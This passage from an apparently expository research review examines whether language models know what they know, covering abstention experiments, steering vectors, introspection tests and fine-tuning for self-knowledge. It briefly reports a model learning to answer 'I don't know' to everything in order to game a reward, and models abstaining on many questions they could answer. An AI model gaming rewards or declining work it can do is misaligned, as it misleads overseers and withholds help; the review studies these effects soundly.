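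The other predictors represent simpler explanations. The researchers measured difficulty by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders. They captured wording and topic by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and keeping the ten main dimensions of variation. They also searched Wikipedia for each question and measured how closely the results matched it.

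The researchers compared the predictors using a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means a perfect fit. Confidence alone scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, wording 0.017 and the Wikipedia measure 0.005. When they analyzed all the predictors together, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any other predictor's.

But these competitors were weak. The ten dimensions captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' meaning, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 questions, which all received a score of zero. The measure of wording also left out the answer options. A model could have abstained whenever the options looked odd, and the analysis would have detected this only if odd options also made a question harder or matched some pattern in its wording.

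### Steering confidence up and down

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so for Phase 3 the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They built the steering vector in four steps:

1. They gave Gemma the Phase 2 prompt with a separate set of questions and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an option.
2. For each question it answered correctly, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the highest probability of any real option.
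3. They selected 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones. They balanced the digits Gemma had chosen, so that the vector would not favor a particular answer position.
4. They subtracted the average activations for the small margins from the average for the large margins. The result was the high-confidence vector, and its opposite was the low-confidence vector.

The researchers then added one of these vectors to a single layer while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. They scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the layer's activations, then multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Its average abstention rate over layers 30 to 40, where the effect was large, was 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

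The questions were the same in every condition, so their surface cues can't explain this difference of 59.5 percentage points. The researchers used no steering as their only baseline and did not report trying random vectors of the same size. But random disturbance is an unlikely explanation, because opposite vectors had opposite effects and stronger vectors had larger effects.

Steering had much less effect on how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. Assuming steering didn't change Gemma's other answers, its accuracy on the extra questions was about 51%. Under low-confidence steering, Gemma had therefore declined many questions it could answer nearly as well as the ones it kept.

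### Did the vector change confidence or the urge to abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention came through the model's confidence and how much through its decision rule, or policy. They measured the confidence route by how far steering raised the probability of the best real option relative to that of abstaining, and the policy route by how far steering changed the chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence in the best option. The confidence route accounted for 67% of the total effect and the policy route for 26%.

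The remaining direct effect was about 39% as large as the total effect, so the three percentages sum to more than 100% and are not shares of a whole. This can happen in logistic models because effects on the odds of abstaining do not simply add up.

A more serious problem is that the measure of confidence is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real option. The measure of confidence was the change in the difference between these same probabilities, so anything that made Gemma abstain more would tend to look like a loss of confidence.

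For example, suppose the best option has a probability of 37%, the other three options total 38%, and abstaining has 25%. If an intervention triples the weight of abstaining without changing the relative weights of the four options, the probability of abstaining rises to 50% and that of the best option drops to 25%. This drop would count as a large loss of confidence in the analysis, even though Gemma is no less sure which option is best.

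The steering vector may have had an effect like this, because the researchers defined it partly by the probability of abstaining. Among the 50 questions used to build the vector, that probability averaged 27% for the small-margin questions and 12% for the large-margin ones. Gemma had answered all 50, however, so the vector did not directly contrast answering with abstaining. The researchers also took the vector from the position where Gemma chooses its response, because vectors usually work best in the context they come from. This makes it more likely that the vector directly affected the choice to abstain.

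In their analysis of Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured while GPT-4o could abstain mostly reflected the decision it had already reached, so they predicted its choices from Phase 1 confidence instead. The mediation analysis also uses confidence measured while the model, in this case Gemma, could abstain. Its 67% is therefore weak evidence that confidence in the answer caused the change.

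A clearer test would leave out abstention and compare the probabilities of the four real options. If high-confidence steering raised the probability of the best option relative to the other three, it would have changed something like confidence in the answer. If it only made abstaining less likely, the relative probabilities of the four options should stay the same.

### A vector from before the abstention option appears

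Kumaran avoided part of this problem in the follow-up study by building new vectors from a stage where the model had no option to abstain. The model was Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning mode switched off. Its prompt contained a question and the answer it had given, and Kumaran recorded its activations right after the answer. One vector contrasted answers with high and low verbal confidence, and the other did the same for token probabilities. Kumaran then removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other.

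Kumaran applied the vectors later, when Gemma 4 had to choose between showing its answer to a user and abstaining. Steering toward low confidence with the verbal-confidence vector made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because Gemma 4 normally abstained on only about 15% of the questions. The vector based on token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

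These vectors could not have encoded the choice of a particular abstention response, because the prompts used to build them offered none. But they might have encoded a readiness to commit to an answer rather than an estimate that the answer is right. A simple classifier using the activations after the answer predicted whether Gemma 4 would later commit to it, with an AUROC of 0.94. A classifier that Kumaran trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only about 0.66.

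The activations formed two groups along the direction that best predicted whether Gemma 4 would later commit to an answer or withhold it. The groups contained 84.3% and 15.7% of the answers, close to the 84.7% it committed to and the 15.3% it withheld. The choice seems to have been largely settled before the model was told it would have to choose. The follow-up therefore strengthens the case that an internal state formed beforehand influences abstention, but there is weaker evidence that this state represents the chance of being right.

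### Telling the model where to set its threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers told the models what confidence threshold to use. They asked each model to estimate, without writing the number down, how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that estimate was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to choose "5" to ask a better-informed model for advice. The researchers repeated the questions with thresholds from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points.

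Higher thresholds made the models abstain more. For GPT-4o, a logistic model based on the threshold alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding Phase 1 confidence raised this to 0.241. The models therefore responded to both the instruction and something related to their earlier confidence. In the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, models hardly responded to larger penalties for wrong answers, but they had to work out a threshold from the payoffs instead of being given one in the prompt.

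Kumaran and colleagues then calculated the instructed threshold at which each model would abstain half the time:

$$T_{50} = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times C$$

Both $T_{50}$ and the confidence $C$ are percentages here, and the formula leaves out question difficulty. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. If it was 80% confident, it would answer at any threshold below 80% and abstain at any threshold above it. The actual models differed considerably:

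| Model | Scale | Shift | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

At 80% confidence, all four models were too cautious. The scale measures how much a change in confidence mattered relative to a change in the threshold. For GPT-4o, one extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold, so its $T_{50}$ rose from about 10% at 60% confidence to 82% at full confidence. Kumaran and colleagues say that GPT-4o and Qwen gave their own confidence too much weight relative to the instruction, and Gemma gave it too little.

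These differences could also come from how the researchers measured confidence. They used token probabilities, which may cover a narrower range than the estimate the model actually uses. If GPT-4o's own estimate varied 1.8 times as much as the researchers' measure, GPT-4o could have a scale of 1.8 while giving that estimate exactly the right weight.

Gemma's scale also depends on the choice of prompt. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 new versions and chose the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt that makes Gemma respond strongly to the threshold would tend to lower the scale, because the scale compares the effect of confidence with that of the threshold.

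Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed the decision rule and left the underlying confidence largely intact. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. But they measured that confidence before giving any instructions, so the instructions might have changed the model's confidence at the moment of choosing without affecting the measurement. The results therefore don't establish that the two stages are independent.

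### What verbal confidence adds

The models also rated their confidence in their Phase 1 answers. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the calibrated probabilities did (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75). The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43).

Even so, each measure improved the prediction of abstention when the researchers added it to the other. The table gives the pseudo-R² for Phase 2, with difficulty, wording and the Wikipedia measure included in every column:

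| Model | Neither measure | Token probability | Verbal confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The same was true in Phase 4, although verbal confidence added almost nothing for DeepSeek. Correcting the ratings for overconfidence did not remove their independent contribution.

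Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that abstention depends partly on a separate evaluation of the answer. They suggest that models may be able to detect errors using information that the token probabilities don't contain. Kumaran's follow-up gives less support for this idea, since the part of verbal confidence that was independent of the token probabilities predicted abstention but not correctness.

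The researchers also looked for both measures in Gemma 3's activations just before it answered in Phase 1. At layer 37, simple linear models explained 58% of the variation in calibrated token probabilities and 39% in verbal confidence. Once the researchers accounted for the activations, neither measure helped much to predict the other. They conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state.

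Those activations also contained other information about abstention. Token probabilities and verbal confidence together predicted whether Gemma would abstain in Phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers controlled for both, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for difficulty, wording and the Wikipedia measure lowered this only to 0.75. The researchers don't know what the extra information represents. It doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right, because a measure of correctness taken from the activations didn't predict abstention after they controlled for the two confidence measures.

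If Gemma uses this extra information, its measured confidence is only part of what determines whether it abstains, and possibly not the largest part.

### Abstaining because no option looks right

The Phase 2 prompt told the model to choose "5" if it didn't see a clearly correct option, so abstention may also be a judgment about the options. A model could treat "5" as "none of the above" and choose it when none of the four options fits the question well, without assessing its own knowledge.

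Some of the evidence fits this explanation. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, Gemma's activations contained almost no information about either measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues argue from this that confidence does not simply reflect features of the question. But it also means the signal they detected arose while Gemma was processing the options, as one would expect if it was judging how well they fit. Gemma's activations might still have contained some information about whether it could answer the question, spread over earlier tokens or in a form that a linear model couldn't detect.

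The models also seemed to reconsider the options when they abstained. DeepSeek's Phase 1 choice was still the most probable option other than abstaining on 91.7% of the questions it answered in Phase 2, but on only 67.4% of those it declined. DeepSeek may have re-evaluated the options, or small changes may simply have more effect when the options' probabilities are close.

Other evidence suggests that the warning isn't the whole explanation. The Phase 4 prompt didn't say that a correct option might be missing, and it described "5" as a request for advice, yet Phase 1 confidence still predicted abstention. In the follow-up, Kumaran removed the warning and repeated the choice between committing and abstaining. GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72.2% to 34.6%. But every model still abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and verbal confidence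 still predicted abstention better than correctness.

The warning therefore seems to affect how often a model abstains more than which answers it withholds. But the Phase 3 steering experiment used the prompt with the warning, so it is unclear whether steering would have as large an effect without it. Even without a warning, a model might abstain because it judges all four options to be poor. Repeating the experiment with free-text answers would make this explanation less likely, because there would be no options to judge.

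### Why confidence looks stronger here than in the Delegate Game

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention. In the Delegate Game, the partial correlation between correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded about 0.3, and surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as uncertainty did. Both studies included GPT-4o and multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions, so the models and subject matter are unlikely to be the only reasons the results differ.

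Much of the difference between the two results comes from comparing different quantities. The figure of 0.3 measures how decisions relate to correctness, while Kumaran and colleagues measured how they relate to confidence. When Ackerman measured uncertainty by entropy, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. GPT-4o's confidence effect in Phase 2 is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.4, so the two results are about equally strong.

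Whether a model chooses to answer is also only weakly related to correctness in both lines of research. GPT-4o's small gain in accuracy in Phase 2 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between answering and being right. For the models without written reasoning in Kumaran's follow-up, the abstention rates after right and wrong answers imply correlations between about 0.04 and 0.24.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence was ten times as strong as their other predictors, but they did not include question length, the type of answer required or the model's own estimate of how many people would know the answer. Ackerman included all three where possible. Adding them to the Phase 2 analysis would show whether confidence dominates there because the models rely less on surface cues or because the researchers measured fewer of them.

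The instructions may explain some of the remaining difference. GPT-4o delegated too rarely in the Delegate Game, but in Phase 2 it declined more than half of the questions, including many it could have answered. The cautious wording of the Phase 2 prompt may have revealed a confidence signal that GPT-4o's tendency not to delegate partly hid in the Delegate Game.

The 59.5-point effect of steering isn't comparable to any of these correlations, because the researchers chose how strongly to steer. A large dose of caffeine will keep most people awake, but that doesn't mean caffeine explains most of the differences in how well people sleep. The steering experiment shows that a large change in Gemma's internal state can change how often it abstains, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary variation in that state affects its decisions.

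Experimenters could combine the two designs by building a steering vector while a model answers ordinary questions, then applying it in the Delegate Game. If the vector changes the model's confidence, high-confidence steering should make it delegate less, even though the response is now "T" instead of "5". If the model still compares its own chance of being right with the teammate's, steering should change its decisions most when those chances are close, and the model should keep delegating to a teammate who is always right. If steering reduced delegation by the same amount regardless of the teammate's record, it would more likely be increasing a general reluctance to give up questions than changing confidence.

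## Whether success in these tests requires introspection

Skeptics are not necessarily convinced that a language model knows anything about itself when it does better than chance at passing on questions, betting or delegating. Their simplest objection is that the question may contain all the information the model needs. For example, anyone can guess that a model will probably get a question about an obscure award wrong, so passing on it may take no self-knowledge.

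### Privileged access

To answer this objection, researchers look for privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same information could not obtain as reliably. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behavior, while others have to infer it from what the person says or how they look.

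Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection so that a process counts only if it gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, but he isn't introspecting, because anyone else who read the thermometer could report the same thing.

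The definition has to limit computation because nothing inside a language model is hidden in principle. Its activations depend only on its input and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so an observer with a copy of the model could run it on the same question and read every activation.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) described a model that seemed to infer its own sampling temperature from a sentence it had just written. In response, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models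 judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none of these judgments were better than chance.

That result has little bearing on confidence. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so it can affect the model only through the tokens the software picks. Uncertainty about an answer, by contrast, can show up in the activations before the model writes anything.

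### The observer control

Psychologists have long compared people's self-knowledge with an observer's guesses. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behavior. In one, shoppers chose among clothes laid out in a row. They picked the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that position mattered. In another, participants guessed which words had influenced their answers, and outsiders guessed which words would have an influence. The outsiders' guesses agreed with those of the participants, but not with the real effects. Both groups had apparently relied on the same common-sense theories.

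An observer could play a similar role in the Delegate Game by predicting whether the player would get each question right. If the player's choices and the observer's predictions both separate the player's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65, the choices aren't evidence of privileged access. If the player scores 0.65 and the observer 0.58, the player may be using information the observer doesn't have. Showing that the observer can predict when the player delegates wouldn't rule out privileged access, because even a player with excellent self-knowledge would be predictable to someone who knew its weak subjects. Ackerman's controls for surface cues are a partial substitute for an observer, since they cover only the cues Ackerman measured.

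Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison outside a game. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers concluded that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. These two figures can't show whether Llama had such knowledge, because it answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well. But the researchers also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness when they tested other models or used no training.

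*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such comparisons can hide privileged access. The models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so an observer model could predict another model's success fairly well just from signs of its own success. To remove this advantage, the researchers looked at the questions that only one model got right.

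Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better for all three models on all three question sets. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC when they added the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible observer. There was no advantage on mathematics. They suggest that whether a model recalls a fact depends on what that particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a math problem depends mostly on the problem.

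Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the observer at a disadvantage, because signs that the observer will succeed now suggest that the other model will fail. That model's advantage over the observer is probably smaller on ordinary questions, and it was mostly absent on the full question sets. The study suggests that models have some private information about whether they know a fact, but an analyst extracted it with probes, so the models didn't have to use it themselves.

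Other comparisons have also produced conflicting results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study it describes, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. But Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it.

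### Predicting labels made from activations

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel tested whether the input alone was enough for success in two other kinds of experiment. The first came from Li Ji-An and colleagues, who adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a readout of it.

Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama models short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They found a direction in the models' activations that separated ethical actions from unethical ones, and labeled each sentence by where the activations it produced fell along that direction. A model then saw a series of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. The models did well, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models could monitor their own activations.

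But a model could also learn that one label usually went with kind actions and apply that rule to the new sentence. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

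Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions along which the activations varied most, identified without ethical labels. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifier typically predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did.

They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. There, a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for instance by claiming that the capital of France was Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favored the fact or the claim, on a scale with three levels. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The table shows the accuracy of the better of two such classifiers:

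| Strength to predict | Most common level | Language model | Input-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, fact | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, claim | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, fact | 42% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, claim | 57% | 42% | 50% |

These results remove the reason for thinking that the models needed to introspect, but they don't show that the models were unable to. In the shuffled version, a model had to learn an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from at most a few hundred examples, which might be difficult even for a system with full access to its activations. Training an ordinary classifier on those activations with the same number of examples would help test this.

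Aoki and colleagues tested control instead of prediction. In Ji-An's version, a model could raise its score by writing a sentence of the right kind. Aoki and colleagues instead made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave it a score after each turn based on its activations. They never told it what the score measured. Some runs rewarded activations associated with, for example, positive sentiment, and others rewarded the opposite.

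The activations or the model's self-reports differed in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 combinations of model, data, layer and measure, but the differences were small and inconsistent. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment data, where a run of high scores could have made the conversation more positive even if the model made no attempt at control. Aoki and colleagues point out that failing this task doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

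### Detecting an injected concept

Singh and colleagues also re-examined Lindsey's experiment. An experimenter tells a model that a "thought" may be injected into its mind, and on some trials adds a direction associated with a concept, such as the sea, to the model's activations. The model has to say whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey reported that Claude models sometimes did this correctly and rarely reported a thought when none had been injected.

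An observer who sees only the text can't solve this task, because the text is the same with or without an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats the result as a demonstration of privileged access. Singh and colleagues agree that the original design meets that condition, but they object that the model might detect only that something is unusual.

They therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. When the models could answer only "injected" or "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also called many of the altered prompts injections. When the models could choose between an injection, an altered prompt and no change, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injection". Gemma mostly answered that nothing had changed.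 Qwen2.5-72B hardly detected injections with two options and did little better with three.

The version with two options is hard to interpret, because "injected" may be the most sensible answer for a model that has no way to report an altered prompt. The version with three options is a fairer test, but the models' failure on it is weak evidence about their access to their activations. A model could recognize an altered prompt just by reading it, since the prompt contains the instruction to obsess over the concept. Failing to do even this suggests that the models had trouble with the task in general. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and their results varied with the wording of the prompt.

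### What applies to passing, betting and avoiding answers

The input-only classifiers are relevant to tests of passing, delegating and betting. A classifier trained on many questions could learn which ones a model tends to get wrong, including from features nobody thought to list. Kumaran and colleagues ran a weak version of this test, using ten dimensions of the question's meaning. A full version would give the classifier the whole question and the answer options, then compare its predictions of correctness with the model's choices.

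Ji-An's models may have learned a rule from labeled examples, but this explanation is less of a problem for the Delegate Game. The game's record doesn't show which of the model's own answers were right, so the model can't learn from it which kinds of question it gets wrong. It could only have learned such a rule in training.

Confusing altered prompts with altered activations matters even less. It can be sensible for a model to pass when it is uncertain, whether because of confusing wording or a gap in its knowledge, and none of the games requires it to say which. A general reaction to strange prompts couldn't explain its choices, because the instructions are the same for every question.

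In the Second Chance Game, an observer could avoid the most obvious answer to each question. To demonstrate introspection, the player would have to outperform such an observer on questions where the two had given different answers at baseline.

The objection about inputs largely doesn't apply to the steering experiment with Gemma, because the questions stayed the same while the abstention rate changed. But the experiment shows only that the steered internal state affects Gemma's behavior, not that Gemma has introspective access to that state. Singh and colleagues make the same point about an intervention by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues.

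### Using a state without representing it

Even a model that beats every observer might not be introspecting in Singh and colleagues' sense. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses activations that represent the review's tone, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. A task that depends on activations seems special to people who can't see them, but the model may solve it in the same way as any other task.

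Singh and colleagues count a process as introspection in the strong sense only if it is second-order. When a model fails to recall a name, some part of it must represent that failure and cause the model to pass on the question. If the model passes only because no name received a high score, the process is first-order, even though the model would pass on the same questions. Perner's distinction between being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain raises the same problem for animals.

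They conclude that no behavioral test alone can settle the question. Settling it would require evidence from inside the model that the two processes are separate, such as an intervention that disrupts the model's judgments about its answers but leaves the answers intact. The steering experiments and the finding that Gemma seems to evaluate an answer before anyone asks for its confidence are steps toward such evidence, but neither shows that the processes are separate.

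For concept injection, Singh and colleagues cite Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a network of components in Gemma 3 27B that detects anomalies. Adding a single learned vector made the model report many more injections but left most of the computation unchanged. Whether a model reports an injection therefore depends partly on how readily it says yes, which post-training influences. But the network could still be a first-order anomaly detector.

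One reply is that this standard may exclude people. Some philosophers hold that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others, without any inner sense. If so, a model shouldn't need an inner sense either. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this view but answer that self-knowledge by inference is much easier to achieve, and that recent claims about introspection in models are about something stronger.

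### The lightweight account and its critics

Comsa and Shanahan defend a less demanding standard. They call their conception of introspection "lightweight" because it requires neither immediate nor privileged access. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish propose a related definition that doesn't require a report. On their view, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to guide its behavior.

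This second definition fits the games well. A model that represents its uncertainty and passes because of it would be introspecting, even if it never described its uncertainty. But the definition still requires the model to represent its state, so a model that passes merely because no answer stands out might not qualify. The lightweight account sets an easier standard, but researchers would still need to find out what kind of signal the model uses.

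In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that both versions leave out what is essential to introspection. One of Zakharova's criticisms is that introspection requires a subject who persists through time, which language models lack. A fictional character's diary may be full of introspection, but no character exists whose thoughts it records. Zakharova cites Jonathan Birch's observation that different data centers may process successive steps of the same conversation, so that no single running system takes part in all of it.

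This criticism is stronger for some tests than for others. A model can decide to skip a question within a single forward pass, so there is little need for a subject that persists beyond it. In the Second Chance Game, the model is questioned about an answer from a separate conversation, so it matters more whether that answer was the model's "own". Even there, the experimenter can define the model's own answer as one produced by the same weights.

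Zakharova also argues that genuine introspection can't be mistaken about whose state it concerns. A person with a headache may be wrong about its cause, but not about whose headache it is. A model that infers its temperature from a sentence could make this mistake, because it could apply the same reasoning to a sentence by another model. The argument works well against self-reports that depend on text, but less well against decisions that depend on a signal in the model's own activations, because that signal can't be about another model's attempt to answer. An observer control would help to show whether the model uses the text or such a signal.

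Zakharova also objects that the lightweight account includes too much, because many systems monitor and regulate themselves but clearly don't introspect. The human body, for example, regulates its temperature without introspecting. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that their definition covers only mental states, and body temperature isn't one. But they leave open which states of an AI system count as mental, so it is hard to say whether a confidence signal is a mental state.

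### Training a model to know what it knows

A third objection is that training may have taught models when to pass or hedge without giving them any insight into themselves. Xiao and colleagues showed how effective such training can be by training Qwen3-8B on a record of which answers eight models had gotten right. Given a question and Gemma 3 27B's answer, it predicted whether Gemma was right with an AUROC of 0.865. Qwen3-8B scored 0.811 when trained only on Gemma's record, so the data about other models helped. The version trained on all eight models had mostly learned how models in general succeed and fail.

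Sangjun Park and colleagues tried to train self-knowledge directly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model a factual question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knew the answer to that question. They measured how well its yes or no predicted whether it had answered correctly:

$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

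The hit rate is how often the model says yes about questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says yes about questions it gets wrong. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, the score is about 1.1. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores zero, however often that is.

Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, tested each copy, and moved the original model toward the changes that worked best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a yes or no, on whether it knew the answer, that matched the result. The point for correct answers was necessary because, when the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question and then truthfully deny knowing the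 answer.

The training helped all five small models:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 without this training. A different method, which trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to report well-calibrated confidence, reduced the model's calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised its score only to 0.43.

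The improvement carried over to three other sets of trivia questions and, to a smaller extent, to questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. It also carried over to a behavioral test in which the model could say "I don't know" instead of answering. On 78% of the questions, up from 60%, Qwen2.5 3B either answered correctly or declined a question it had gotten wrong. This test is similar to the Pass Game, but it had no payoffs, and "I don't know" kept its ordinary meaning.

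Park and colleagues say their measure separates self-knowledge from biased responding. It corrects for a general tendency to say yes, but not for surface cues. Suppose half the questions look easy and a model gets 90% of them right, while the other half look hard and it gets 10% right. If it says yes to every easy-looking question and no to the rest, its hit rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Its score is then about 2.6, which Park and colleagues would consider near-perfect, although anyone could have given the same yes-or-no answers by judging how hard the questions look.

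Their best evidence against this explanation comes from invented facts. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the set from about 1% to 52%. They then gave it the self-knowledge training only on ordinary trivia. Its score on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, even though it had never practiced judging whether it knew those facts.

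If the researchers chose the half at random, an observer could not easily tell from a question's wording whether the model had learned the answer. The model would need private information about its own training. That information might still be cruder than knowledge of the answer. The model saw the questions when it was taught the answers, so it could have said yes to any question that seemed familiar. Researchers could test this by showing the model some of the fictional questions without their answers. If it then claimed to know those answers, it would be relying on familiarity.

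A skill learned through training can still be metacognitive. Monkeys also need training before they can bet or decline a test. The trained response is metacognitive if it depends on the subject's own state rather than on features of the question. But training for a particular test can create a mechanism that works only for that test, so Singh and colleagues studied models without such training.

### Many tasks or one rule

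In reply to the objection about training, Ackerman argues that stored rules become a less likely explanation as models succeed at more unfamiliar tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of having learned each rule, the chance that it had learned the rules for all ten tasks would be about one in a thousand. But this holds only if the tasks need different rules.

Existing tests do little to meet that standard. The Pass Game and the Delegate Game use the same questions, and avoiding questions that look hard helps in both. The four question sets vary in subject and format, but few models succeeded on all of them. The Second Chance Game requires a different rule, although avoiding the obvious answer might be enough. In the story game, models that couldn't reason in writing did no better than chance at tracking their own knowledge. Wang's five measures of confidence hardly agreed with each other, which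 is hard to explain if models rely on either a general sense of what they know or a single rule for every choice.

The tasks are also becoming less unfamiliar, since models trained after Ackerman's paper appeared in 2025 may have learned from descriptions of the games.

A stronger test would combine the Delegate Game with invented facts. Experimenters could teach a model a random half of the facts, show it all the questions equally often, and then let it delegate, without training it to judge its own knowledge. They could give an observer model the same questions and the same record of the teammate's performance. Because the taught facts were chosen at random and all the questions were equally familiar, the model would gain little by delegating questions that seemed difficult or unfamiliar. If it still delegated mostly questions about facts it hadn't learned, and the observer couldn't identify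 those questions, then the questions themselves, or a stored rule about how they look, would be unlikely to explain its choices. The test wouldn't show whether the model represented its own ignorance or delegated only because no answer stood out, which is a question about its internal workings.
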